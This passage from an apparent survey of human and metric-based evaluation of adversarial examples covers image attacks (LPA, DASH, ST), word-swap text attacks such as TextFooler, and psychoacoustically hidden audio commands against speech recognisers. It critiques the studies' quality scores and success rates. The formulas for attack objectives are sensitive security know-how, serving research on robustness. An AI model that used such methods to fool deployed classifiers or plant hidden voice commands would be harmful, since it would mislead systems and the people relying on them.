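The most common design adds a quality term to the loss, so the attack minimises the probability of "dog" plus λ times the quality loss. With λ = 1, the totals for A to D are 0.90, 0.62, 0.28 and 0.22, and the attack picks D. With λ = 3, they are 0.90, 0.66, 0.44 and 0.62, and it picks C. With λ = 10, it picks B, which has the lowest total (0.80) but doesn't fool the network. The same λ usually has to be used for every image, and a value that suits an easy photograph may be too strict for a hard one.

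A hard limit instead excludes any image whose quality loss exceeds it. With a limit of 0.10, the attack chooses C, which has the lowest probability among A, B and C. With a limit of 0.05, it fails. Every successful image meets the limit, so the success rate is easy to interpret.

The third design leaves the attack unchanged and filters its results. An attack that produces only D fails the check, even though C would have passed, so it helps to generate several candidates. Rejected images still have to count as attempts in the success rate. If 800 of 1,000 attempts fool the network and 500 of those pass the check, the success rate is 50%. Reporting 80% alongside the quality scores of the 500 that passed would mix results from two different sets of images.

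### From human choice to a perceptual limit

Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019), in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, had a person guide the search. Their program generates a batch of randomly altered images, blacks out those that don't fool the network, and shows the rest with the original. The person picks the few that look closest to the original, and the program generates the next batch around them. The search needs only these picks, not a numerical score for each image. The researchers used three rounds of 20 candidates for colour changes, and 100 or 180 rounds of four for changes to individual pixels.

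They also tested whether people agree on which images are closest. Twenty participants each picked five images from sets of up to 20, and a person's picks differed from the group's by an average of 0.73 images. How much agreement this shows depends on the size of the sets, which contained only candidates that had fooled the network. With 20 images, random picking would give a difference of about 3.75, so 0.73 would be strong agreement. With six images, random picking would give about 0.8.

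Salamati and colleagues then attacked digit networks trained to resist small L∞ changes. The human-guided search succeeded 46.7% to 83.3% of the time, compared with 0% to 36.7% for FGSM at the training budget. But the human-guided search was not held to that budget, and its images counted as long as people could still read the digit. These results show that the networks fail on readable digits, but not that the changes are hard to see.

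Khormali and colleagues optimised several scores at once in 2020. Their search changes a limited number of pixels, discards candidates that don't fool the network, and ranks the rest by a weighted sum of four differences from the original:

0.4 · pixel distance + 0.2 · edges + 0.2 · Fourier + 0.2 · shape

The edge term compares the number of detected edges, the Fourier term measures the perturbation after splitting it into coarse and fine patterns, and the shape term compares edge directions. Adding these three terms cut the average edge difference on traffic signs from 3.45 to 1.3, although the L2 distance rose from 3.34 to 3.7.

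The Fourier term adds less than it seems to, because for a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, the size of the Fourier transform is always 28 times the L2 distance. The reported averages for handwritten digits fit this, with an L2 distance of 3.5 and a Fourier score of 99.8. The weights alone don't show how much each term contributes, because the scores they multiply have different scales. If the terms entered the sum on the scales the paper reports, the L2 and Fourier terms together made up about 98% of the total for digits.

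Seventy people labelled some of the finished images and chose the original label for 92.5% of the digits and 94.4% of the CIFAR-10 pictures. That supports label validity, but nobody asked them whether the images looked altered.

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, introduced a hard limit on LPIPS. Their strongest attack, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), searches for

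maximise L(f(x′), y) − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

L measures how far the highest-scoring wrong class is ahead of the correct one, d is the LPIPS distance, and ε is the limit on d. The penalty is zero when d is within the limit and grows as d exceeds it, and the program adjusts λ to bring d within the limit. A second attack resembles PGD, but it needs an approximate search to return an image to the allowed region because LPIPS has no equivalent of clipping each pixel.

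Laidlaw and colleagues had Amazon Mechanical Turk workers judge how noticeable seven kinds of perturbation were at several strengths. LPIPS matched their judgments well across all seven. For a given level of visibility, LPA was by far the strongest attack. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it reduced the accuracy of the study's most robust classifier to 2.4% with changes that the researchers describe as imperceptible.

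### DASH and defended models

Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues (2025), in *DASH*, a paper presented at the CVPR conference in 2026, built an attack out of ten existing ones, including FGSM, PGD and Carlini and Wagner's. Each attack alters the image, and DASH takes a weighted average of the results. It then passes that average to another stage, where the attacks start again. To learn the weights, it minimises

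1.3 · (probability of the correct class) + 1.0 · (1 − SSIM)

With these numbers, the objective favours attack success over image quality. Lowering SSIM from 1 to 0.94 worsens the objective by 0.06, while lowering the correct class's probability by just five percentage points improves it by 0.065. DASH also learns one set of weights for all images, so the SSIM term controls average quality but doesn't guarantee a minimum for each image.

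The tests used 1,000 images each from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with seven defended networks and seven rival attacks. This table shows five of the attacks on Bartoldson and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network. The average success rate includes results without cleaning and after four kinds of cleaning, such as JPEG compression.

| Attack | Success, no cleaning | Average success | SSIM | LPIPS | FID |
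|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 97.3% | 74.8% | 0.953 | 0.0206 | 55.3 |
| AutoAttack | 73.2% | 65.7% | 0.875 | 0.0264 | 53.1 |
| DiffAttack | 73.6% | 73.4% | 0.829 | 0.0369 | 51.6 |
| AdvAD | 61.3% | 57.0% | 0.835 | 0.0269 | 49.4 |
| DASH | 97.6% | 97.2% | 0.939 | 0.0132 | 49.2 |

DASH's average success rate was 97.2% to 99.6% on the three CIFAR-10 networks and 99.2% to 99.8% on the three CIFAR-100 networks. On the ImageNet network it was 97.0%, with an SSIM of 0.965. DASH clearly beat the two diffusion attacks, DiffAttack and AdvAD, whose designers aimed for changes people would not notice.

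Carlini and Wagner's attack, a tougher comparison for DASH, has no SSIM term, yet its images had a better SSIM than DASH's on four of the seven networks, including the ImageNet one. It also succeeded on at least 97% of images on every network when the images weren't cleaned first. DASH's main advantage was that its images still fooled the networks after cleaning. Nafi and colleagues explain that Carlini and Wagner's loss stops pushing an image toward misclassification once the network is wrong, while DASH keeps lowering the probability of the correct class.

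These success rates can't be compared with RobustBench's, where the network in the table still classifies most test images correctly under AutoAttack at 8/255. DASH has no pixel limit on the finished image. Most of its component attacks can change a value by up to 7/255 in each stage, so three stages can change it by up to 21/255, and Carlini and Wagner's attack has no limit per value. The changes accumulate in much the same way as in the faulty attack that Fort described, but DASH allows this. AutoAttack's 73.2% success rate also suggests a budget well above 8/255, since the researchers tried several settings for the rival attacks and kept the best results.

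Accumulated changes may also explain part of the benefit of using several stages. On one CIFAR-100 network, a single stage without cleaning fooled the network on 72.9% of images, at an SSIM of 0.985. Adding a second stage raised success to 100% but lowered SSIM to 0.946. Nafi and colleagues think the extra stage helps the search escape poor solutions, but it also allows larger changes. They didn't ask viewers to judge any of the images.

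### A penalty on the largest changes

Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, a paper from October, tried to improve transfer attacks without putting a quality metric in the loss. Their method, ST, wraps around an existing attack and penalises the largest change to any colour value:

maximise J(x + δ) − λ · ‖δ‖∞ subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

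The penalty is awkward to combine with the pixel limit in a single step, so ST gives it a separate list of numbers, v, with one entry per colour value. Leaving out an optional smoothing step, each round does two things:

δ_new = clip(δ + α · (u − v))

v_new = P(v + β · (2δ_new − δ))

The original attack supplies the direction u. Entries in v grow where the perturbation is large and shrink it there in later steps. P keeps the total size of v below λ by subtracting the same amount from every entry, stopping at zero, so v mainly reduces the largest changes. This two-part approach is called a primal-dual method.

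The main test used 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs and a budget of 16/255. The researchers built the attacks on ResNet-50 and reported average success over that network and seven others. The table covers four of the seven attacks they tested, and each cell shows the original attack followed by its ST version.

| Attack | Success | PSNR | LPIPS | NIQE | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 32.0% → 32.3% | 28.6 → 30.6 | 0.155 → 0.128 | 8.3 → 6.7 | 40.9 → 42.5 |
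| MI-FGSM | 42.9% → 44.2% | 26.9 → 29.5 | 0.289 → 0.198 | 13.1 → 10.4 | 59.9 → 57.7 |
| MDCSMEF | 81.2% → 83.0% | 28.1 → 28.6 | 0.214 → 0.199 | 7.1 → 6.7 | 112.3 → 109.1 |
| OPS | 96.1% → 95.7% | 26.2 → 27.0 | 0.293 → 0.257 | 6.8 → 5.8 | 143.2 → 136.0 |

Including ResNet-50 in the average makes the attacks look more transferable than they are. If PGD fooled ResNet-50 every time, it fooled the other seven networks only about 22% of the time on average.

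The paper also reports MS-SSIM, DISTS, TOPIQ, CLIP-IQA and a measure of change in coarse detail, for nine quality scores in all. Across the seven attacks, LPIPS improved by 17.1% on average, NIQE by 13.7% and MS-SSIM by 2.1%. FID for PGD was the only score that got worse. For MI-FGSM, a version of FGSM that builds up momentum over several steps, the PSNR values imply that the typical change fell from 11.5 brightness levels to 8.6. The largest change generally stayed at 16/255, so the penalty seems to work by leaving fewer values at the limit.

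Dai and colleagues tested whether ST is better than simply using a smaller budget by varying the budget of attacks with and without it. At equal success rates, the ST versions had better quality scores over most of the range. But the choice of attack mattered far more than the penalty. To fool the networks on about half the images, MI-FGSM needed a budget of 22/255 and its ST version 20/255, while MDCSMEF, a stronger transfer attack, needed 6/255 with or without ST. Strong attacks produce worse-looking images than PGD at the same budget of 16/255, but they can reach PGD's success rate with much smaller changes.

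The researchers also built attacks on a vision transformer and compared them with three transfer attacks designed to be stealthy. At about 63% success, the ST version of OPS had an LPIPS of 0.042, compared with 0.156 for CAME, 0.162 for TESSER and 0.320 for PS Attack. Most of this lead probably comes from OPS itself, because ST lowered LPIPS on this network by only 7.1% on average at the full budget.

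### When an attack optimises its own judge

A serious objection to using any of these scores as a target is that once an attack has optimised a metric, a good score no longer shows that people would barely notice the changes. Suppose the changes in 100 candidate images are equally visible and a metric's scores differ only because of random errors. The image with the best score is then the one with the most favourable error. A gradient search can exploit such errors much more effectively than picking the best-scoring image from 100.

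In *Demiguise Attack*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2021) replaced the distance term in Carlini and Wagner's attack with PSNR, SSIM or LPIPS. All three versions fooled the network every time. The PSNR version left obvious noise. The SSIM version put much of its noise along the four edges of the picture, perhaps because pixels near a border fall in fewer of the metric's sliding windows, so changing them affects the score less.

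From a few examples, the researchers judged by eye that the LPIPS version looked clean, even though its perturbations were large and sometimes resembled changes in lighting. An attack based on the method later came third in the 2021 ImageNet competition, where people rated the finalists' images, but that attack targeted four networks at once.

One reply is to judge the images with a metric that the attack didn't optimise. DASH, whose loss contains SSIM, does fairly well on this test. Its LPIPS was better than Carlini and Wagner's on five of the six CIFAR networks. However, a second metric can't reveal a weakness that it shares with the first. In the supplement to *DASH*, replacing SSIM with LPIPS in the loss unexpectedly made LPIPS slightly worse, at 0.0155 instead of 0.0139. Scale may again be the reason, since 1 − SSIM was about four times as large as LPIPS on these images, so the same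 weight would penalise LPIPS much less.

Using several metrics makes it harder for an attack to exploit one of them, but the nine scores in the ST study are not independent. Six of them compare the image with its original, and all six tend to improve when the perturbation shrinks. OPS scored better than PGD on NIQE, which doesn't use the original, but worse on PSNR, LPIPS and FID.

The metrics also influenced the ST attacks indirectly, because Dai and colleagues chose each attack's λ to get the best quality scores on the same 1,000 images they used for the results. This probably inflates the scores only a little, since they tuned one number per attack, but choosing λ on separate images would have avoided the problem.

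The remaining reply is to ask people, which Dai and colleagues didn't do. They call human studies the natural next step. A good study would show viewers the same photographs attacked with and without the quality term, with budgets adjusted so that both versions of the attack succeed equally often. Comparing two versions would cost roughly £430 at SCOOTER's prices.

### Training on quality-limited examples

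Adversarial training usually protects a network best against the kind of change used in training. In one example from Laidlaw and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 network trained against L∞ attacks kept 49% accuracy under L∞ attacks and 55% under recolouring, but only 19% under L2 attacks and 5% under an attack that slightly bends the image.

Perceptual adversarial training uses a faster version of LPA to generate the training examples. The LPIPS limit allows many kinds of change, so the network learns to resist more than one. Laidlaw and colleagues tested the trained network on ImageNet-100 with five attacks: L∞, L2, bending, recolouring and changes to JPEG compression data. They counted an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all five.

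| Training | Accuracy against all five attacks |
|---|---|
| L∞ attacks | 0.5% |
| L2 attacks | 12.3% |
| LPIPS-limited attacks | 32.5% |

The third network had not trained directly on any of the five attacks, so its result is good evidence that a broader limit on quality can produce broader protection. It still failed on about two thirds of the images. Addepalli and colleagues' experiments suggest that a quality limit can also discourage training examples that no longer match their labels, as their LPIPS penalty did. Neither DASH nor ST has had a similar test, because their developers used the images only to attack existing networks.

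## Human evaluations of adversarial text

A pixel can change by one brightness level without anyone seeing it, but when an attacker changes a word, readers see the new word, which may change the sentence's meaning. Attackers can invisibly swap in lookalike characters, such as a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin "a", but software can easily undo this. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, point out that two different texts are never entirely indistinguishable, so researchers have to decide what an attack must leave unchanged.

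The distances used for images don't show whether altered text keeps its meaning. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) explain in *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* that counting altered words, as L0 counts altered pixels, gives the same result whether the new words are similar to the old ones or opposite. Language models represent each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and words with similar uses have similar lists. But a slightly shifted list usually doesn't match any word, so the attack has to use a real word whose list is close to the shifted one.

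### A synonym that changes the review

TextFooler, a popular attack from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), removes each word in turn to measure how much the model's prediction changes. It then replaces the most important words with supposed synonyms, one at a time, until the model gives a different answer.

One test used a review that called a film "always watchable yet hardly memorable". BERT, a language model trained to classify reviews, labelled it negative with 83.9% confidence. TextFooler replaced "hardly" with "just", and BERT labelled the new version positive with 99.8% confidence.

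"Hardly" and "just" can be synonyms, since "she had hardly arrived" and "she had just arrived" mean nearly the same thing. But people will forget a "hardly memorable" film and may remember a "just memorable" one. The new review is arguably more positive, so it isn't clear that BERT made a mistake. In a clearer example from the same test, TextFooler changed "beautifully articulated portrayals" to "terribly jointed portrayals", and BERT reasonably switched its prediction from positive to negative.

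Chiang (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, found that four widely used methods of choosing replacement words produced a large share of invalid ones. One cause is that synonym lists don't account for the sense a word has in the sentence.

### Four requirements and the usual checks

Morris and colleagues illustrate several requirements with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

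- Meaning: "a winter's day" would change it.
- Grammar: "Shall I compares thee" is wrong but still easy to understand.
- Naturalness: "Am I gonna compare thee" is clear, but a reader may suspect that someone altered it.
- Unchanged label: the correct answer to the model's task must stay the same.

An edit can preserve a text's meaning without preserving its correct label, or the reverse. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning, but it changes the correct label if the task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's. Changing "the film was wonderful" to "the meal was wonderful" alters the meaning but keeps the sentiment label.

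Researchers often check these requirements automatically, for example by measuring edit distance, the number of characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. Turning "possible" into "impossible" takes two edits and reverses the meaning, while turning "film" into "movie" takes five and hardly changes it.

Sentence-embedding similarity works with meaning more directly. A network turns each sentence into a list of numbers, u or v, and the program calculates the cosine of the angle between them:

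similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Identical sentences get a similarity score of 1, but a sentence and its opposite can also score highly because they share a topic and most of their words. In a long review, replacing one word with its opposite may barely change the score. Chiang found that word and sentence similarity filters don't reliably remove invalid word swaps.

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. If the model gives the n words probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

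perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log pᵢ)

A text in which every word has a probability of 1/50 has a perplexity of 50, and lower values suggest more natural writing. However, "the food was awful" can be as predictable as "the food was great", and slang or an unusual name can raise perplexity even in natural writing.

Grammar checkers apply rules, so they miss odd but grammatical wording. In one example from Morris and colleagues, TextFooler changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction".

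### Six attacks at similar strengths

A weak attack can look better than a strong one just because it changes less. In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) therefore adjusted six attacks until each reduced a sentiment classifier to roughly the same accuracy, then compared the altered texts. They used Yelp business reviews and Rotten Tomatoes film reviews.

Three of the attacks adapt methods from images. They shift the word embeddings and replace each shifted embedding with the nearest real word, which often produced incoherent text. On short Yelp reviews, the researchers used BLEU, a score from 0 to 100, to measure how much wording the altered reviews shared with the originals. One of the three attacks, FGM, scored 34.6 when it reduced the classifier's accuracy from 96.8% to 93.0%, but only 2.7 when it reduced accuracy to 72.7%. The score for HotFlip, which swaps whole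 words, fell only from 92.6 to 80.0 over a similar range of accuracy.

Crowd workers who had passed a quiz then judged the three best attacks, with about 50 examples per setting. They rated whether the new text was a good paraphrase, how natural it was, and whether its sentiment was positive or negative. On the Yelp reviews, only TextFooler produced good paraphrases. Stronger attacks generally produced less readable text, although workers rated TextFooler's stronger examples slightly more natural than the originals.

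Embedding similarity and a fluency score based on a language model broadly agreed with human ratings. BLEU did not, because HotFlip produced poor paraphrases that kept most of the original words. An acceptability classifier that Xu and colleagues tried earlier had rated some of the incoherent text as very acceptable. The agreement with human ratings is between averages for only three attacks, not between scores for individual texts.

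TextFooler may have done well partly because the setting was mild. It could change at most seven words, and the classifier still labelled 73.6% of the short Yelp reviews correctly, so the attack succeeded mostly on reviews that were easier to attack.

### Thresholds based on human judgement

TextFooler's developers asked judges whether altered film reviews were similar, ambiguous or dissimilar to the originals, and reported an average similarity of 0.91 out of 1. Morris and colleagues tested TextFooler at full strength and got much worse ratings. They highlighted the changes and asked ten people per example whether the changes preserved the original meaning, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack, an older method, averaged 2.70.

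The wording of the question probably explains much of the difference, because two sentences that share most of their words look "similar" even if one key word has changed. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) adds that crowd workers are unlikely to compare long documents in detail.

Morris and colleagues also mixed altered and original film-review sentences and asked people which were computer-altered. People flagged 57.0% of the altered sentences and 18.6% of the originals, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.1 on the sensitivity scale from the image studies.

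The researchers then used ratings to set stricter limits. People generally agreed that a swap preserved meaning if the two words had an embedding similarity of at least 0.9. TextFooler's limit was 0.5. For whole texts, the new limit was 0.98. The new attack applied both limits at every step, along with the grammar checker LanguageTool.

| Dataset | Success, original limits | Success, strict limits | Meaning rating, original | Meaning rating, strict |
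|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Rotten Tomatoes sentences | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |

The attack on "hardly memorable" was among those that no longer worked. Removing the limit on word similarity raised the success rate on the Rotten Tomatoes sentences the most, from 10.6% to 52.9%. Removing the limit on sentence similarity instead raised it to 28.7%, and removing only the grammar checker raised it to 11.6%.

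So most of TextFooler's success depended on loose checks. But the strict results probably understate how many reviews have a valid adversarial version, because a similarity limit also rejects some good synonyms, and the attack tried only word swaps. Loose limits had also distorted comparisons between attacks. TextFooler's developers had reported that it succeeded more often than GeneticAttack, but under the same strict limits GeneticAttack's search succeeded slightly more often, 12.0% of the time against 10.6%.

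People can also check the finished texts. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) proposes a "real" success rate, which counts only examples that people think have kept their meaning. For *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), a benchmark built from 14 kinds of attack, Wang, Xu and colleagues had five people label each automatically generated example that passed the initial filters. They kept an example only if at least four people chose the original label. After this filtering, TextFooler's success rate on film-review sentences fell from 95.4% to 9.0%.

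The paper's abstract attributes the loss of around 90% of examples to changed meanings and misled annotators, which overstates the problem. Automatic filters had already removed 60% to 80% of examples for failing to fool other models or changing too many words. Of the rest, annotators disagreed too much on 30% to 40% and chose a different label for another 20% to 30%, which together make up at least half of the texts they saw.

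### Nine attacks and 378 readers

Most earlier human studies were small. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, found only six attack papers that tested both label validity and naturalness, and five of those had fewer than ten participants. Some recent studies are still small, such as *Q-FAKER* (2025), which used four evaluators.

Dyrmishi and colleagues recruited 378 people and tested nine attacks that replace words in film and service reviews of up to 50 words. Each person first saw five altered and five original texts, one at a time, and for each one gave its sentiment and said whether a computer had altered it. In later questions, participants saw altered texts beside their originals.

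| Texts | Original label chosen | Suspected of alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| BERTAttack | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% |

Readers chose the wrong label for 28.1% of the altered texts and 11.2% of the originals, so the attacks added about 17 percentage points to the error rate. The suspicion rates give a d′ of about 1.1, almost the same as in Morris and colleagues' study.

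BAE and CLARE use a language model to suggest words that fit the sentence. Readers found their texts among the least suspicious, but chose the original label only slightly more often than chance. A word can fit the sentence and still reverse its sentiment, as when "terrible" replaces "wonderful". IGA and Kuleshov had the opposite problem, as readers recognised the sentiment but often found the texts suspicious.

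The ranking isn't entirely fair, because suspicion rose with the share of altered words and the attacks had different limits. FGA and IGA could change at most 20% of the words, while the study included changes of up to 40% from the other attacks. The researchers also sampled small and large changes evenly where they could, so the averages may differ from what each attack normally produces.

Readers' suspicion was strongly linked to how clear they found the text. They suspected 86.8% of the altered texts whose meaning they found unclear but only 25.5% of those they found very clear.

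Dyrmishi and colleagues report that readers suspected texts with grammar errors less often than texts without them (44.6% against 73.0%). I suspect that the researchers reversed the answers, because the questionnaire asked whether the text respected grammar rules, so "yes" meant that it had no errors. If so, readers suspected texts with errors more often, as one would expect. A reversal would also explain why the attacks with the most reported errors in this part of the study tended to have the fewest when readers also saw the original texts (rank correlation −0.8).

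The side-by-side question was directly about added errors, so this problem doesn't affect it. Readers reported added errors in 40.6% of the altered texts, while the grammar checker LanguageTool found errors in only 17.7%. If LanguageTool finds no errors in a text, that is therefore weak evidence that people will find the grammar acceptable.

### Which examples improve a model

Researchers also train models on adversarial texts, and the texts that score highest on quality are not necessarily the best for this. When Morris and colleagues added TextFooler's examples to BERT's training data, accuracy on ordinary reviews fell. Adding examples made under the strict limits raised accuracy slightly, but there were only 825 of these, against TextFooler's 7,382. Neither set made BERT significantly harder to attack.

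In *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) tested how well training defends a model against attacks written by people. The model, BERT, had to decide whether a statement followed from a passage, contradicted it, or did neither. People had written misleading statements in three rounds, targeting stronger models in the later rounds. The researchers trained BERT on the first round plus generated examples, and tested it on the other two rounds.

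They compared TextFooler with two generators that learned from the first round. The first, direct imitation, used a language model trained to write similar statements. The second, ICE, also used a small classifier to steer each new statement toward the intended label. ICE often recombined old material. For example, it combined statements about the growth of Nassau County and a resort called Crystal Mountain into "Crystal Mountain population increased from 2010 to 2016".

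| Added training examples | Correct labels | Attack success | Accuracy, round 2 | Accuracy, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| TextFooler | 51% | 98% | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| Direct imitation | 39% | 87% | 39.1% | 40.2% |
| ICE | 78% | 88% | 43.4% | 39.9% |

The success rates are for attacks on the model trained without generated examples, and count only correctly labelled statements. TextFooler's examples had more correct labels than direct imitation's and a higher success rate, but were much less useful for training. They were also closer to the second round than direct imitation's in an automatic comparison of the text collections. None of these three measures reliably predicted which examples would help training most.

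ICE had the most correct labels and gave the best result on round 2, so this doesn't show that correct labels are unimportant. The experiment can't isolate the effect of labels because it used only three generators, which differ in many ways. The gains are also modest in absolute terms, since random guessing among three answers would be right about 33% of the time. Sinha and colleagues didn't compare the examples' grammar or naturalness, and nobody wrote new attacks against the improved models.

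### Language models as writers and graders

A language model can rewrite a whole passage instead of swapping words. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) compared people with Llama 3.3, an older open-weight model. Both rewrote personal stories to fool a classifier meant to distinguish true stories from invented ones. They had up to ten attempts and received the classifier's output after each.

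A separate group of 349 people rated how realistically each story followed from a three-sentence summary of the original. Llama's versions scored as well as the originals, but the human versions scored lower, so Pfründer and colleagues discarded the 70 lowest-rated of 293 human rewrites and none of Llama's 278. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), an earlier study of word swaps, also found that people preserved the original sentiment less well than algorithms did, though the results were similarly natural. However, the summaries left out most details, so Pfründer and colleagues' raters could have missed small changes of meaning. They also didn't judge whether the stories seemed altered.

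| Task | Llama 3.3 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Make an invented story pass as true | 90.6% | 52.7% |
| Make a true story pass as invented | 4.2% | 52.2% |

Paraphrasing alone accounted for part of Llama's success. When the researchers asked it only to paraphrase the invented stories, without mentioning deception, 35.4% passed as true after one attempt, compared with 53.8% after one attempt with the adversarial instructions.

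Language models also grade adversarial text, as GPT-4o did with images. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged whether altered texts had kept their meaning, and two people judged 150 of the same examples. The paper measures agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p is the share of examples on which two judges agree, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. If they agree on 82% and chance would give 50%, κ is 0.64. Gemini's κ was 0.680 with one person and 0.639 with the other, and the two people's κ with each other was 0.634. Gemini therefore agreed with each person about as much as the two people agreed with each other, although they often disagreed about what counts as the same meaning.

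That result doesn't necessarily apply to other models or questions. *SentAttack* (2026) had a GPT model rate fluency from 1 to 5 and ignore meaning, so a high score doesn't show that the text kept its meaning. In *LBA* (2026), GPT-4o graded film reviews altered by five attacks. Even for the best attack, it rated only 38.0% of the reviews as fluent and labeled 66.2% correctly, compared with 91.5% of the originals. Some of the wrong labels may have occurred because the attack fooled GPT-4o too, so the study also had people classify the texts.

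## Quality tests for audio, tables and graphs

Sound is closer to images than to text, because an attacker can change a recording slightly at every moment without replacing anything a listener would recognise. Tables and graphs are harder to judge by eye, so the relevant test may be whether an expert or a piece of software can detect the change.

### How loud the added noise is

A digital recording is a list of numbers, typically 16,000 per second for speech. By adding a small perturbation, an attacker can make speech-recognition software write down a sentence that nobody said. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, did this to DeepSpeech, a speech-to-text network, and measured the perturbation's loudness relative to the recording in decibels:

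dB = 20 · log₁₀(max |δᵢ|) − 20 · log₁₀(max |xᵢ|)

"Audio Adversarial Examples: Targeted Attacks on Speech-to-Text" attacked 100 recordings with ten target sentences each and succeeded every time. The perturbations averaged −31 dB relative to the recording, so the perturbation's peak was about 2.8% of the recording's peak. The paper compares this to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. The 95% interval ran from −45 dB (0.6%) to −15 dB (18%), so some perturbations were much louder than average.

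This measure compares only the loudest moments of the recording and the perturbation. Suppose a speaker's voice peaks at 10,000 and the perturbation at 280. In a pause where the recording varies by only 50, a perturbation of 280 is more than five times as loud as the recording. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares total energies, has the same weakness. *TransferBreaker* (2026) kept the SNR at 27 dB, so the noise had about 1/500 of the speech's energy, and still describes a steady hiss that may be faintly audible between words.

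### Hiding noise under louder sounds

People can't hear a tone below a certain level, which depends on its pitch. As *Dompteur* (2021) explains, another sound can raise that level, especially at nearby pitches, which is called auditory masking. MP3 compression uses masking to discard details that listeners wouldn't hear, and an attacker can use it to decide where to put noise.

Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, took their hearing thresholds from MP3 compression and attacked a speech recogniser called Kaldi. For each moment t and frequency k, the attack aims for

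D(t, k) ≤ H(t, k) + λ

Here D is the level of the change, H the hearing threshold and λ the permitted excess, all in decibels. The attack takes smaller steps wherever little room remains. These are the results for speech after 500 steps, except that the SNR column covers only successful examples:

| Permitted excess (λ) | Word errors in the hidden sentence | Average excess over the threshold | SNR |
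|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold used | 2.1% | 10.1 dB | 15.9 dB |
| 40 dB | 11.1% | 6.5 dB | 17.9 dB |
| 20 dB | 36.4% | 5.5 dB | 21.8 dB |
| 0 dB | 138.2% | 3.1 dB | 19.4 dB |

The error rate can exceed 100% because Kaldi may add words that are not in the target sentence. A stricter threshold makes the attack less reliable. The best setting in the last two columns is 20 dB by SNR but 0 dB by the hearing threshold. Listeners rated the 0 dB versions slightly higher, but the difference was significant only against the 40 dB versions.

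In the first of two listening tests, 22 people typed what they heard. Their word error rate was 12.59% for the originals and 12.61% for the altered recordings, and nobody understood a hidden command, which is good evidence of label validity. In the second, 27 people whose answers passed the screening rated sound quality from 0 to 100 with the original available for comparison. They rated versions made with the hearing threshold above versions made without it, but usually rated the original highest. Neither test shows whether someone who heard only the altered recording would suspect anything.

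Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, came closer to testing that. Their attack on Lingvo, another speech recogniser, minimises

ℓ(f(x + δ), y) + α · average over k of max(p(k) − θ(k), 0)

The first term falls as Lingvo's output approaches the target sentence y. In the second term, p is the perturbation's level at frequency k and θ is the masking threshold. If the threshold is 40 dB, noise at 35 dB adds nothing to this term and noise at 46 dB adds 6. The search first finds a quiet perturbation that makes Lingvo output y, then removes the limit on the perturbation's size and reduces only the audible part. All 1,000 attacks succeeded.

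Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people online, removed three who failed the control questions, and compared their method with Carlini and Wagner's:

| Listeners' answer | Clean recording | With masking | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It contains noise" (one recording) | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| "They are identical" (compared with the original) | 85% | 76% | 24% |
| Chose the original as more natural | – | 66% | 82% |

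The first row corresponds to a d′ of about 0.1 with masking and 1.3 without it, on the sensitivity scale from the image studies. Listeners could therefore barely detect the masked noise when they heard a single recording, but they did somewhat better than the 50% expected from guessing when they could compare it with the original. The four-point gap in the first row was not statistically significant.

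The noise became much more obvious when the attack had to work despite echoes in a room whose layout the attacker didn't know. In simulated rooms, the masked version succeeded about half the time, and 83% of listeners heard noise in it, compared with 6% for clean recordings (d′ of about 2.5). An attacker who was uncertain about the target's conditions had to make a larger change, as with transfer attacks on images.

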